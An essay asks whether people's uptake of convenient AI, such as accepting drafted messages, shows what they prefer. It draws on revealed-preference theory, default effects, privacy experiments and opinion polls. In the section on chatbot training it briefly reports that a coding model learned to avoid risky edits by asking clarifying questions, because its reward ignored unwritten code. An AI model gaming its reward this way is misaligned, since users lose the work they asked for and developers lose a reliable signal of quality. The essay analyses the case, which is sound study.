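# Does Going Along with Convenient AI Show What People Want?

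## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. Developers therefore need evidence of what people want, and the most plentiful evidence is how people use AI, such as which tools they take up, which answers they keep and which suggestions they accept. But many people use AI tools that save them effort while saying that they distrust AI or would like less of it. If both the use and the complaint are evidence, it is not obvious which one a developer should build for.

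Ana, an invented user, lets an assistant write her messages to her family because the draft is already there when she opens the conversation. She accepts nearly every draft, but when someone asks, she says she would rather write the messages herself.

Perhaps Ana prefers the drafts to what she would have written, at least once she counts the minutes saved, and her answer doesn't reflect that preference. Or perhaps she never compared the two. The draft is a default, meaning what happens if a person does nothing, because it stays in the message box unless she deletes it. It also offers convenience, which is a saving of time, effort or attention for the user. Someone in her position can fall into acquiescence, which is going along with something without having judged it better, because declining takes effort or attention or is socially difficult. An observer would see Ana press send in either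 case and couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### The argument from adoption

There is a short argument for going by what Ana does:

1. People adopt AI freely.
2. What people freely adopt, they prefer.
3. AI should serve what people prefer.
4. So adoption shows what developers should align AI to.

"Adoption" covers both using a tool and accepting its particular outputs. Ana has done both, and the argument could be sound for one but not the other. She might be glad to use the assistant for her tax forms and still not want it involved with her mother.

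There are serious reasons to judge what people want by what they do. People don't always describe their preferences accurately, and when Ana says she would rather write to her family herself, she may be describing the daughter she would like to be. Going by conduct also spares developers from deciding for people what is good for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds some practical advantages: a system can observe behaviour directly and use what it observes to respond to situations as they arise, and welfare economists have already studied the approach at length.

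A parallel argument runs from adoption to consent: people adopt AI freely, and whoever freely adopts a thing consents to it, so people have consented to AI. This would be tacit consent, which is inferred from conduct rather than stated. The argument from adoption concerns what AI systems should aim at, while the argument from consent concerns what companies have permission to do. Either argument could fail while the other stands, because a person can consent to something without preferring it, as when a tenant accepts a rent rise she would prefer not to pay. A dinner guest can also prefer the dish the host chose without having agreed to anything. Consent has conditions of its own, such as knowing what one is agreeing to.

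Each step needs its own test. Whether people adopt AI freely (premise 1) depends partly on the pressure they feel from others who already have it, which "Using AI because others do" covers. The argument depends most on premise 2, the step from adopting to preferring, and three sections address it. "When a choice shows a preference and when it shows acquiescence" covers the logic of the inference, "What surveys and valuations say about using AI and approving of it" compares conduct with opinion, and "Liking an AI's answer now and judging it later" compares verdicts at different times. Premise 3 makes preferences the thing to serve, and "What makes an attitude considered, and what authority it has" discusses whether some preferences have a better claim to be served than others. Someone who accepts all the premises still has to turn a record of behaviour into a usable account of what people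 want, the problem in "Learning values from what people do". "Whether adopting AI counts as consenting to it" covers the consent argument. "Asking individuals what they endorse" and "Asking groups to deliberate" discuss what developers could do besides observing behaviour.

### What "prefer" means in the argument

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that social scientists should use only rankings, which show that a person puts A above B but not by how much. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice, with no reference to anything in the chooser's mind.

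According to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), a consumer who chooses a bundle of goods x when another bundle y was available reveals a preference for x over y. For a shopper, "available" means affordable. If p is the day's prices, buying x reveals a preference for x over every bundle y that would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y).

This yields a test only if choices are consistent, so Samuelson added a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Hands summarizes it in *The Road to Rationalization* by saying that someone who chooses A when B is available would choose B only when A is not available. Suppose a canteen sells soup and salad, and a customer who can afford either chooses soup on Monday. If she chooses salad on Tuesday because the soup has run out, she satisfies the condition. If she chooses salad on Tuesday when both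 are available and she can afford either, she violates it, and the theory cannot assign her a single ranking.

Later economists extended the condition to chains of choices, ruling out a person who reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed that a finite record of prices and purchases meets a slightly relaxed version of this condition exactly when the purchases maximise some utility function (a rule that assigns each bundle a number). An economist can then treat the shopper as if pursuing the highest number, but the theorem doesn't show what the shopper was thinking.

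The test does little to settle Ana's case. Suppose her options each evening are "send the draft" and "write my own". If she sends every draft, she satisfies the condition, whether she loves the drafts or merely puts up with them. If she deletes one draft in thirty, she strictly violates it. An economist would probably make her choices consistent again by describing the options in more detail. The deleted draft was about her father's operation, which makes it a different option from a draft about dinner. This is reasonable, but it makes her revealed preference depend on how an observer describes her options.

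Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the view that now appears to dominate in economics and psychology is that a preference is a ranking in the person's mind. The entry defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". On that view, a choice is evidence of a preference, but the two can differ.

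The argument from adoption must use "prefer" in one sense throughout, but it can easily slip between two. If preferring something just means choosing it when other things were available, premise 2 is true by definition, and nobody needs to investigate Ana further. But premise 3 is then hard to believe, because it is unclear why AI should serve a mere pattern of choices. If preferring something means judging it better, premise 3 is plausible again, but premise 2 becomes a factual claim about people that may be false. Revealed preference is therefore useful in its evidential sense, meaning a preference inferred from what a person chooses among the available options. That inference can be mistaken, most obviously when refusing is harder than accepting.

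### What else Ana might want

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. Ana said she would rather write the messages herself, which conflicts with her revealed preference. Nothing so far shows which is the better guide to what she wants. She may have answered without thinking, or said what she thought the other person hoped to hear.

A considered attitude is a view a person holds after getting relevant information and thinking it over. Ana does not have one yet. She might find out whether her mother can tell which messages the assistant wrote, think about which messages matter to her, and conclude that drafts are fine for arranging a visit but wrong for a condolence. That view would match neither her conduct nor her remark. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) supports a stronger point, that people seldom have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar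 situations and instead form them by reflecting. If so, Ana would partly create her view by thinking about the question, and different ways of prompting her to think might lead to different views.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own choice or desire after examining it. It is narrower than a considered attitude, which can be about anything, including AI drafts in general or other people's use of them. Ana could conclude that there is nothing wrong with drafted messages and still dislike how readily she sends them. She could also believe that people ought to write to their families themselves and still approve of her own shortcut during a month when she was working nights.

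*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a formal version, which scores a whole course of events by how far the person supports it afterwards:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the state of the person's preferences at a chosen end time T, and D measures how much someone with those preferences supports what happened. For Ana, τ might be a year of messages and T the evening she rereads them. D depends on T, since after a week she may remember only the time saved, but after ten years she may wish the thread had more of her own words. The formula does not specify how to find D. That requires elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what a person wants or values.

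### Alignment, and aligned to what

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical problem, how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative one, which values or principles it ought to follow. He considers six possible targets, and Ana's assistant would behave differently under each. An assistant that follows instructions drafts when she tells it to and takes her words literally. One that follows her intentions also works out what she meant. If the target is revealed preferences, the assistant keeps drafting because she keeps sending the drafts. If the target is informed preferences, it does what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. An assistant that served her interests might encourage her to write for herself, if that keeps her close to her family, whether or not she asked. One aligned with values would do what it morally ought to do, as Ana or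 her society defines that, and might give some weight to her mother's wish to know who is writing.

Premise 3 picks preferences from this list, and combined with premise 2 it picks revealed preferences. Gabriel instead favours principles that combine several of the targets and that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because people's preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adaptive (adjusted to the options they have). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the objection to preferences of every kind, because people construct them from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences therefore carry information about those things but are not the proper target themselves. On that view, Ana's conduct is still evidence,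 but it should be considered alongside other evidence.

### How choices train a chatbot

This dispute matters outside philosophy and economics because developers train AI systems on people's choices. The standard method works roughly as follows.

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue almost any text, but it has no steady tendency to be helpful. To give it one, developers collect human judgements. A rater sees a request with two candidate answers and marks the better one, or gives a single answer a rating. The developers then train a second model on a large number of these judgements. This is the preference model. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the answers they passed over. A common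 formula ties the scores r to the picks:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal. It predicts that raters pick A about 73% of the time if A leads by one point, and about 88% of the time if A leads by two.

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The preference model stands in for the raters on a vast number of answers that none of them read. The formula assumes that each pick is a noisy sign of how good the rater found the answer. But a rater who picks the longer answer because checking both is tedious produces the same data as one who picks it after comparing them carefully.

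Developers can also use feedback from customers instead of hired raters. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe doing this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is a model that writes and edits software in the coding tool Cursor. They release a version of the model to users, turn the users' responses into reward signals, adjust the model, test it for regressions, and release it again. A cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

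An edit that a programmer leaves in place is much like a draft that Ana sends. If the maker of her assistant used the same procedure, every message she let through would count in favour of whatever produced it, while her remark that she would rather write them herself would count only if someone built a way to record it. Training also strongly optimises whatever the signal measures. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a higher reward makes for a better model, by definition, if the reward "truly captures what users want", but whether it would do so for Ana's assistant is the question in dispute.

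Developers no longer train models only on human ratings and user behaviour. They also write long specifications of how a model should behave and have AI systems compare or grade answers against them, so much of the feedback now comes from machines. This weakens the link between what people click and how a chatbot turns out, but someone still has to decide what the specification says. For Ana's assistant, that means choosing whether it should fill the message box unasked, wait until she asks for help, or offer her a few notes and let her write the sentences. The person choosing will probably have data on how many drafts users send, but may have none on whether users are glad they sent them.

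## When a choice shows a preference and when it shows acquiescence

The argument from adoption holds only if people think that whatever they freely adopt is better than the alternatives. Each draft Ana sends would then be good evidence that she thinks it is better than a message she would write herself. Economists and philosophers have disputed this kind of inference for half a century, and experiments with pension plans and digital wallets have shown that people's choices can change substantially even when their options stay the same.

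### What an observer must know besides the choice

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that Samuelson could define preference without referring to the chooser's mind. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) pointed out that the consistency conditions look reasonable only if a person has a ranking in mind and acts on it. Otherwise there is no reason why a canteen customer who picks soup on Monday shouldn't pick salad on Tuesday.

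Sen also used the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the donkey had eaten from the left one, an observer would have recorded a preference for the left, but the donkey may have had no view about which was better and eaten only to avoid starving. Ana may be in the same position when her mother is waiting for an answer and either message would do.

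People also choose things they expect to be worse for themselves, out of duty or good manners. Sen (1977) calls this commitment in *Rational Fools* and illustrates it with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. The first boy would have chosen the small apple even though he wanted the large one. Ana could likewise be using the assistant because her brother set it up for her and she doesn't want to seem ungrateful.

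The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a different objection, that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains it with a story about Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be wrong, and would probably also be wrong about what she does next time. If Ana sends drafts because she believes her mother can't tell, she might stop when she learns that her mother spots every one, even though she wants the same things as before.

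Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. He thinks its defenders fairly demanded that economic theories be testable, but turned this demand into a needless ban on mentioning what people think.

Someone who knows what a chooser believed can sometimes infer a preference even from a mistaken choice. In an example from *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, a man watches a coin land heads six times, then arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails he arranges the opposite. If he wrongly believes that a run of one result makes the other more likely, he is putting blueberries on the outcome he expects each time, so he likes blueberries more. An observer unaware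 of this belief might think he has a strange taste for matching fruit to coin flips. Choices therefore remain useful evidence despite the objection from belief, provided the observer knows something about what the chooser believed.

### The case for studying only choice

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economists at Princeton, wrote the best-known defence of the opposite view, *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They argue that economics and psychology answer different questions with different evidence. An economic model makes predictions only about choices, so facts about brains or feelings cannot refute it. When economists call a change an improvement for someone, they mean that she would choose it if she could. Her motive, whether pleasure, duty or impulse, is outside their subject.

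Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychology can be useful to economists, as the economist Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), so their position is narrower than it may sound. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), finds their central point perfectly sensible, since a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complains that they come close to defining economics as a separate subject.

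On this view Sen's examples are not a serious problem, because a model of the boy's choices needs only to predict that he will take the small apple. Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* describes a later group of economists who also regard Sen's objections as harmless. Economists can also answer Hausman by trying to infer a person's beliefs from the bets they accept. Inferring preferences from choices works less well for things that nobody gets to choose. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), by Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, mentions preferring one season to another, and the courses of action someone would favour if he were emperor of Rome. Preferences about what everyone else does with AI are often like this.

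Defining preference as choice has practical advantages. Economists mostly have data on choices, so the definition removes a step of inference. It also keeps economics separate from neuroscience, protects it from doubts about any particular psychological theory, and lets one model cover people who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that economists could have the last three benefits while treating preferences as real states of mind, if they defined those states by their causes and effects. They would not need to know how the brain produces those states. And removing a step of inference helps only if the result is something economists can use. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, the preference can't explain why anyone chose it.

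A record of Ana's past choices may be enough for a company that wants to forecast how many drafts she will send next month. But a designer deciding what to build has a different problem, because the design affects her choices. Suppose Ana sends drafts when they are already in the message box and writes her own messages when the box is empty. Her choices reveal a preference for drafts under the first design and for writing under the second. The designer can't pick between the designs by asking which one gives Ana what she chooses, because both do.

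The designer could let Ana choose between the designs, which would be in the spirit of Gul and Pesendorfer's definition. That is a good idea, but the settings page also has a default, and Ana may never open the page. Gul and Pesendorfer's reply defends a science of choice against some bad objections. It gives no reason to optimize a product for people's choices, and they did not write it for that purpose.

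### Acquiescence and the states that resemble it

A person acquiesces in something when the trouble of declining it helps to explain what she does and she has not concluded that the thing is better. This can happen whether or not the thing is good for her. Ana might acquiesce in drafts that she would be delighted with if she thought about them. Her conduct is then poor evidence either way about whether she wants drafts.

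Several other states of mind would produce the same record of sent messages:

- **Preference.** Ana has compared the draft with what she would write, counted the time, and thinks the draft better overall. She would go to some trouble to get one.
- **Habit.** She sends drafts because she did so yesterday. A habit can begin with a real judgement and outlast it, so it may still carry information about what she wanted when she formed it.
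- **Indifference.** She has thought about it and doesn't mind either way. She follows the default, as an acquiescent person does, but overriding her choice would cost her nothing.
- **Reasonable delegation.** She has decided that the assistant is good enough at arranging visits, and no longer checks those drafts. She hasn't judged each message, but she has judged the policy, and she would take the job back if the assistant began to get dates wrong.
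- **Resignation.** She would like the drafts to stop and believes that nothing she does will stop them.

Resignation is the furthest from preference, since a resigned person has made a negative judgement. Draper and Turow's *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, so they stop trying. Draper and Turow call this a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview with the University of Sydney, Nora Draper adds that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting on privacy, alone or together. If so, a company that benefits from resignation also receives fewer complaints, and may assume that people are satisfied.

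The boundaries are blurry. Ana may begin by acquiescing, form a habit, and decide after a year that she approves of it. She may also delegate the appointments but acquiesce in the condolences, and a single acceptance rate would then mix delegation with acquiescence.

### When saving effort is what someone wants

An effortless choice can show a real preference. People buy washing machines because they don't want to wash clothes by hand, and nobody doubts that they prefer the machine. Felman, Kerridge and colleagues observe in *Reflections on the Cloak of Convenience* that the more convenient people consider a technology, the more likely they are to welcome and adopt it. This is what one would expect if convenience is a real benefit. A nurse who lets an assistant draft her shift notes so that she can go home may be expressing a clear preference.

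Whether accepting an AI draft shows a preference depends on where the saving comes from. A draft that is already in Ana's text box might save her four minutes of writing, which is a benefit of the draft itself. It may also take her two seconds to delete, so accepting it saves her that effort too. A designer can remove the second saving without changing the first by leaving the box empty and putting two buttons beside it, "draft" and "write". If Ana still presses "draft", she probably wants to save the four minutes. If she doesn't, avoiding the deletion influenced her earlier choice more than saving writing time did.

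Even a sincere wish for convenience rests on assumptions that may be false. *Convenience AI* (Leonelli and Mussgnug, 2025) examines what scientists assume when they use AI for work they find routine. Calling a tool convenient means that it makes something faster or easier for a particular person than some alternative would. The comparison assumes that the tool does the same job as what it replaces.

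Leonelli and Mussgnug discuss machine-learning systems that estimate poverty from satellite images or mobile phone records, without anyone visiting households with a questionnaire. This is convenient for the analyst, though not necessarily for the household. The estimates are cheaper, but they can miss extreme poverty and short-term changes. The visits were also often the researchers' only contact with the people they studied. Some of the labour saved goes into cleaning data, protecting privacy, and handling complaints from people whom the system wrongly excludes from aid.

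Leonelli and Mussgnug write about scientific research, but the same questions apply to Ana. A draft is a good substitute if she only needs to tell her mother when the train arrives. But if part of the job is to spend five minutes thinking about her mother, the draft saves time by leaving that part out. She may not notice, since Leonelli and Mussgnug also argue that people who adopt a tool for its ease have little incentive to examine what else it changes. A real preference for saving effort can therefore lead people to acquiesce in whatever else the tool changes.

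### How far defaults and small costs move people

The classic evidence on defaults comes from American workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its savings plan. Before April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join, choosing how much to pay in and where to invest it. From that month, the company automatically enrolled every new employee at 3% of salary, with all the money in a low-risk money market fund. Employees could decline or change either setting.

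The most useful comparison is between people who joined the company in the year before the change and those who joined in the year after. From April 1998 both groups could take part without waiting, and both had to work there for a year before the employer contributed. The groups differed mainly in what happened if they did nothing.

Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of them also kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default money market fund, a combination very few earlier employees had chosen. The employer added 50 cents for each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary, so anyone who stayed at 3% after the first year received only half of the available match. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as the company's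 advice. Those employees had a reason for keeping the default, but it was mistaken if the company hadn't meant to recommend anything.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, report similar effects at four other firms that made the same kind of change. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees had joined when they had to sign up, and 86% to 96% were members when they had to opt out. At least half of the employees at each firm therefore seem to have followed the default, whichever way it was set.

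The savers may still have wanted to save. At one company, two thirds of survey respondents said they saved too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. For many savers, staying out of a plan was probably the acquiescent choice, and automatic enrolment brought them closer to what they wanted. Similarly, low use of an AI tool that takes an afternoon to set up is weak evidence that people have rejected it.

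Smaller obstacles than a form can matter too. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) used a project that gave bitcoin to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked the students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered half of the students, chosen at random, pizza in return. Among students who got no offer, 5.3% protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses, compared with about 2.5% of those offered pizza. Students who had expressed more concern about privacy responded to the pizza much as the others did.

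About 95% of the students gave at least one valid address without being offered anything, and the pizza changed what about three in a hundred did. People often retell this as a story about students who sold their friends for pizza, which overstates the pizza's effect. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy", and the high rate without pizza fits that. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that students trusted researchers at their own university. Stated concern about privacy predicted little of what students did, but we can't tell from the experiment what each student believed would happen to the addresses.

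The second part of the experiment is better evidence of acquiescence. To receive the bitcoin, students had to choose a digital wallet from a list. The wallets differed in how far they exposed transactions to the public, to the company running the wallet, and to the government. The researchers shuffled the list, so that the most private wallet was sometimes first and sometimes further down. Athey and colleagues found the following shares of students choosing the most private one:

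| Privacy from | Most private wallet listed first | Listed lower down |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 77.8% | 64.8% |
| The company running the wallet | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| The government | 12.0% | 8.2% |

A wallet's position on a list doesn't affect how well it protects transactions. Some students may still have chosen sensibly, since a person who expects to use a wallet once has little reason to study the whole list. But a company that inferred students' views on surveillance from their choice of wallet would partly have been measuring the effect of its own page layout.

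Showing a random half of the students extra details about the trade-offs between wallets had mixed effects. The details cut the effect of list position from about 18 percentage points to 8, both for privacy from the public and for privacy from the company. But they also made students much less likely to choose the wallet that best hid transactions from the company, apparently by drawing attention to other things. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, conclude that information did not reduce people's tendency to act against their stated privacy preferences. In a third part of the experiment, reassuring but irrelevant text about encryption made students slightly less careful, but the effects were barely distinguishable from chance.

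### What separates choices from preferences

Beshears and colleagues identify five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to be a poor guide to what they want. One is passive choice, as with the pension defaults. Another is complexity, which leads people to put off decisions or avoid complicated options. Across retirement plans, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds offered. When two firms let employees join by accepting a single ready-made package, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the other options remained available.

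People also choose badly when they have little experience of the results, and when marketing has shaped what they see. Fees for funds that track the same American share index differ by a factor of ten, and better service doesn't explain the difference. AI tools often combine these problems. A new user can't easily compare twenty settings, has never used an assistant for ten years, and has learned most of what she knows about it from the company that sells it.

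The remaining circumstance is a choice with costs now and benefits later. In the numerical example that Beshears and colleagues give, a person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Suppose that writing to her mother costs Ana 4 units of effort on Wednesday and brings her 6 units of satisfaction afterwards. On Sunday both lie in the future, and the plan looks worthwhile:

−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

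On Wednesday evening the effort is immediate, and the same plan looks bad:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She intends all week to write and then sends the draft. If she could commit herself on Sunday, she would reveal a preference for writing, but on Wednesday she reveals the opposite. These choices don't determine which preference an assistant should serve. Someone must also judge whether her view on Sunday deserves more weight, and there is a fair case for her view on Wednesday, since that is when she is tired.

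### Five tests

A developer can't observe Ana's judgement directly, but can change her situation and see what she does. Each of the following tests rules out some explanations of her behaviour but not others.

One way to test whether a choice shows a preference is to see whether people still make it when the default changes. Suppose a company gives half its users a message box with a draft already in it and the other half an empty box with a "draft" button. In the first group 90% send a draft, and in the second 40% ask for one. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to reason from such figures. If a default only ever pulls people towards itself, then 40% of users would take a draft under either design, 10% would refuse one, and 50% would go along with whatever they found. The share who prefer drafts is therefore between 40% and 90%. Among users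 who would choose the same way under both designs, 80% (40 out of 50) prefer drafts.

To apply that 80% to everyone, the company would have to assume that people who follow defaults want the same things as people who don't. This is doubtful, because many who follow defaults may have no view at all. The test also can't distinguish acquiescence from indifference, so the company would have to ask people which it was. It could also set no default and require an answer. When one firm told new employees to decide about its pension plan within 30 days, about 95% did. Beshears and colleagues report that enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate.

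**Does the choice persist after a small change in effort?** The change should be small compared with the benefit that supposedly explains the choice. If Ana values the four minutes that a draft saves, an extra two seconds to request it should hardly matter to her. If her use halves, she was probably not weighing the four minutes. The developer should vary the effort of both getting and refusing drafts, since extra effort can deter people who want drafts from requesting them and people who don't from refusing them. "Learning values from what people do" covers how to include this effort in a formal model.

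**Does it survive better information?** Ana could learn how often her mother recognises a draft, or see her last twenty messages side by side. If she then changes what she does, her earlier choices probably rested on a false belief or on not having thought about it. If she doesn't, the developer has learned less, because a little information often has no effect even when the stakes are plain. In one study that Beshears and colleagues describe, a short survey explained the employer's contribution to workers who were missing out on it, and they still didn't enrol. Information is more likely to have an effect if it arrives at the moment of choice, and the test is more informative if the user has clearly understood it.

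**Does the choice survive the option of a collective rule?** People choosing individually take everyone else's conduct as given. Ana might send drafts because the rest of her family does, and still vote for a family agreement that everyone will write their own. This is consistent, but her messages alone would never reveal it. The test also helps detect resignation, because someone who has given up on acting alone may still want a rule that works. If Ana would oppose the rule, that is some evidence that she approves of drafts for more than her own convenience. Her answer is only a stated preference unless she can actually vote. "Using AI because others do" discusses cases in which many people's individual choices differ from the collective rule they want.

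**Does the choice hold up over time?** Experienced users have usually made and corrected more mistakes. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a person about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The newcomers' fees probably reflect mistakes rather than a preference for paying late. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to choices that people still make after long experience. But learning needs feedback, and Ana may get none if her mother is too polite to mention the drafts. Long use can also turn acquiescence into habit, or lead her to stop wanting what she no longer does. So it also helps to ask her to choose in advance, perhaps on a Sunday for the week ahead, and to compare that choice with what she does on Wednesday.

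The results may conflict. Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments give advice, or set a default that people can leave, only when the various measures of what people want tend to agree, and otherwise not intervene. The maker of Ana's assistant can't entirely avoid intervening, because an empty box is also a default. The maker can come closest by asking her once, with both options equally easy to pick, and asking again after she has tried her choice for a few months.

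## What surveys and valuations say about using AI and approving of it

Most of those tests require control of the product. Pollsters don't have that, but they can ask thousands of people whether they use AI and what they think of it. In the United States, AI use has grown while opinion of AI has become more negative. Several possible explanations for this don't require anyone to be using AI against their own judgement, so it is weaker evidence against the argument from adoption than it looks.

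### Use and opinion in the United States

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 49% use chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use one every day. Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, so someone who had tried ChatGPT once counted as a user. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use them. The new wording sounds stricter, so the growth is probably real, but the 16-point rise is not an exact measure of it.

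Pew also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. This is weaker evidence of adoption, because search engines show the summaries whether or not anyone wants them, much as Ana's assistant fills her message box. At least 11% of adults read the summaries but don't use a chatbot.

When Pew asked what effect AI would have over the next 20 years, more people expected harm than good:

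| Effect of AI over 20 years | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| On them personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

In addition, 63% said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 64%, from a poll published in October.

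People were much more positive about what chatbots do for them. Of all adults, 30% said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users see a benefit and one in ten see harm. For relationships, 6% said chatbots help and 7% said they hurt, while most users noticed no effect.

Poll results can depend heavily on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that all recruited people at random. Negative answers about AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the split varied with the wording. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. On Pew's question, the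 ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026.

These are stated preferences, and most people probably gave them within seconds. "Asking groups to deliberate" covers what happens when people get information and time to think before they answer.

### Heavier users in other countries

Gallup, another polling company, worked with Microsoft to survey about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall, but that worry was high in Western countries. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). People who used AI more tended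 to trust its results more, feel better about it and expect more good from it.

This roughly fits the argument from adoption, but the United States fits it poorly. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans are worried about AI, as are 68% of those who use it daily. More than half of daily users in Canada also have fears about it. In Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, about half of people use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

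The link between use and approval has several possible causes. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the biggest unanswered question is whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. People who come to dislike AI may also stop using it, which would leave a satisfied group of heavy users even if experience improved nobody's opinion.

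Much of the optimism can't come from experience. On average, 57% of the people surveyed had never used AI, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Comparisons between countries also need care, because a question that people find easy in one country could confuse people in another, as Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

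### What users would take to give up AI

People can give an opinion without giving anything up, so their opinions are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice to keep using AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in dollars. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a payment. Each person got a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

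One answer reveals little, since a person who refuses $20 might settle for $25 or hold out for $2,000. But different people saw different offers, so the researchers could estimate how the share who accept rises with the payment p:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

They chose α and β to fit the answers. The median valuation is the payment that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β), or about $11. To find the mean, they plotted the share of users who would refuse each payment and took the area under that curve from $0 to $500. This gave $124.50. They then multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

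$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

Economists call this consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% refused to give up every AI tool for a month even for $500, while half of users would do so for about the price of lunch. If each person who refused is counted at $500, that group contributes $60 to the mean, almost half of it. Using the median instead would shrink the annual figure to about $16 billion. That wouldn't be a valid total, but it shows how much of the $172 billion depends on the users who value AI most.

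For heavy users, these results support the inference that people who adopt AI prefer it. Frequency of use was the best predictor of valuation, and regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users'. The results are harder to interpret for the typical user. A low valuation could mean that she has been going along with AI without caring much about it, or that she likes it but has decent alternatives. Ana might accept $15 because she can write her own messages for a month.

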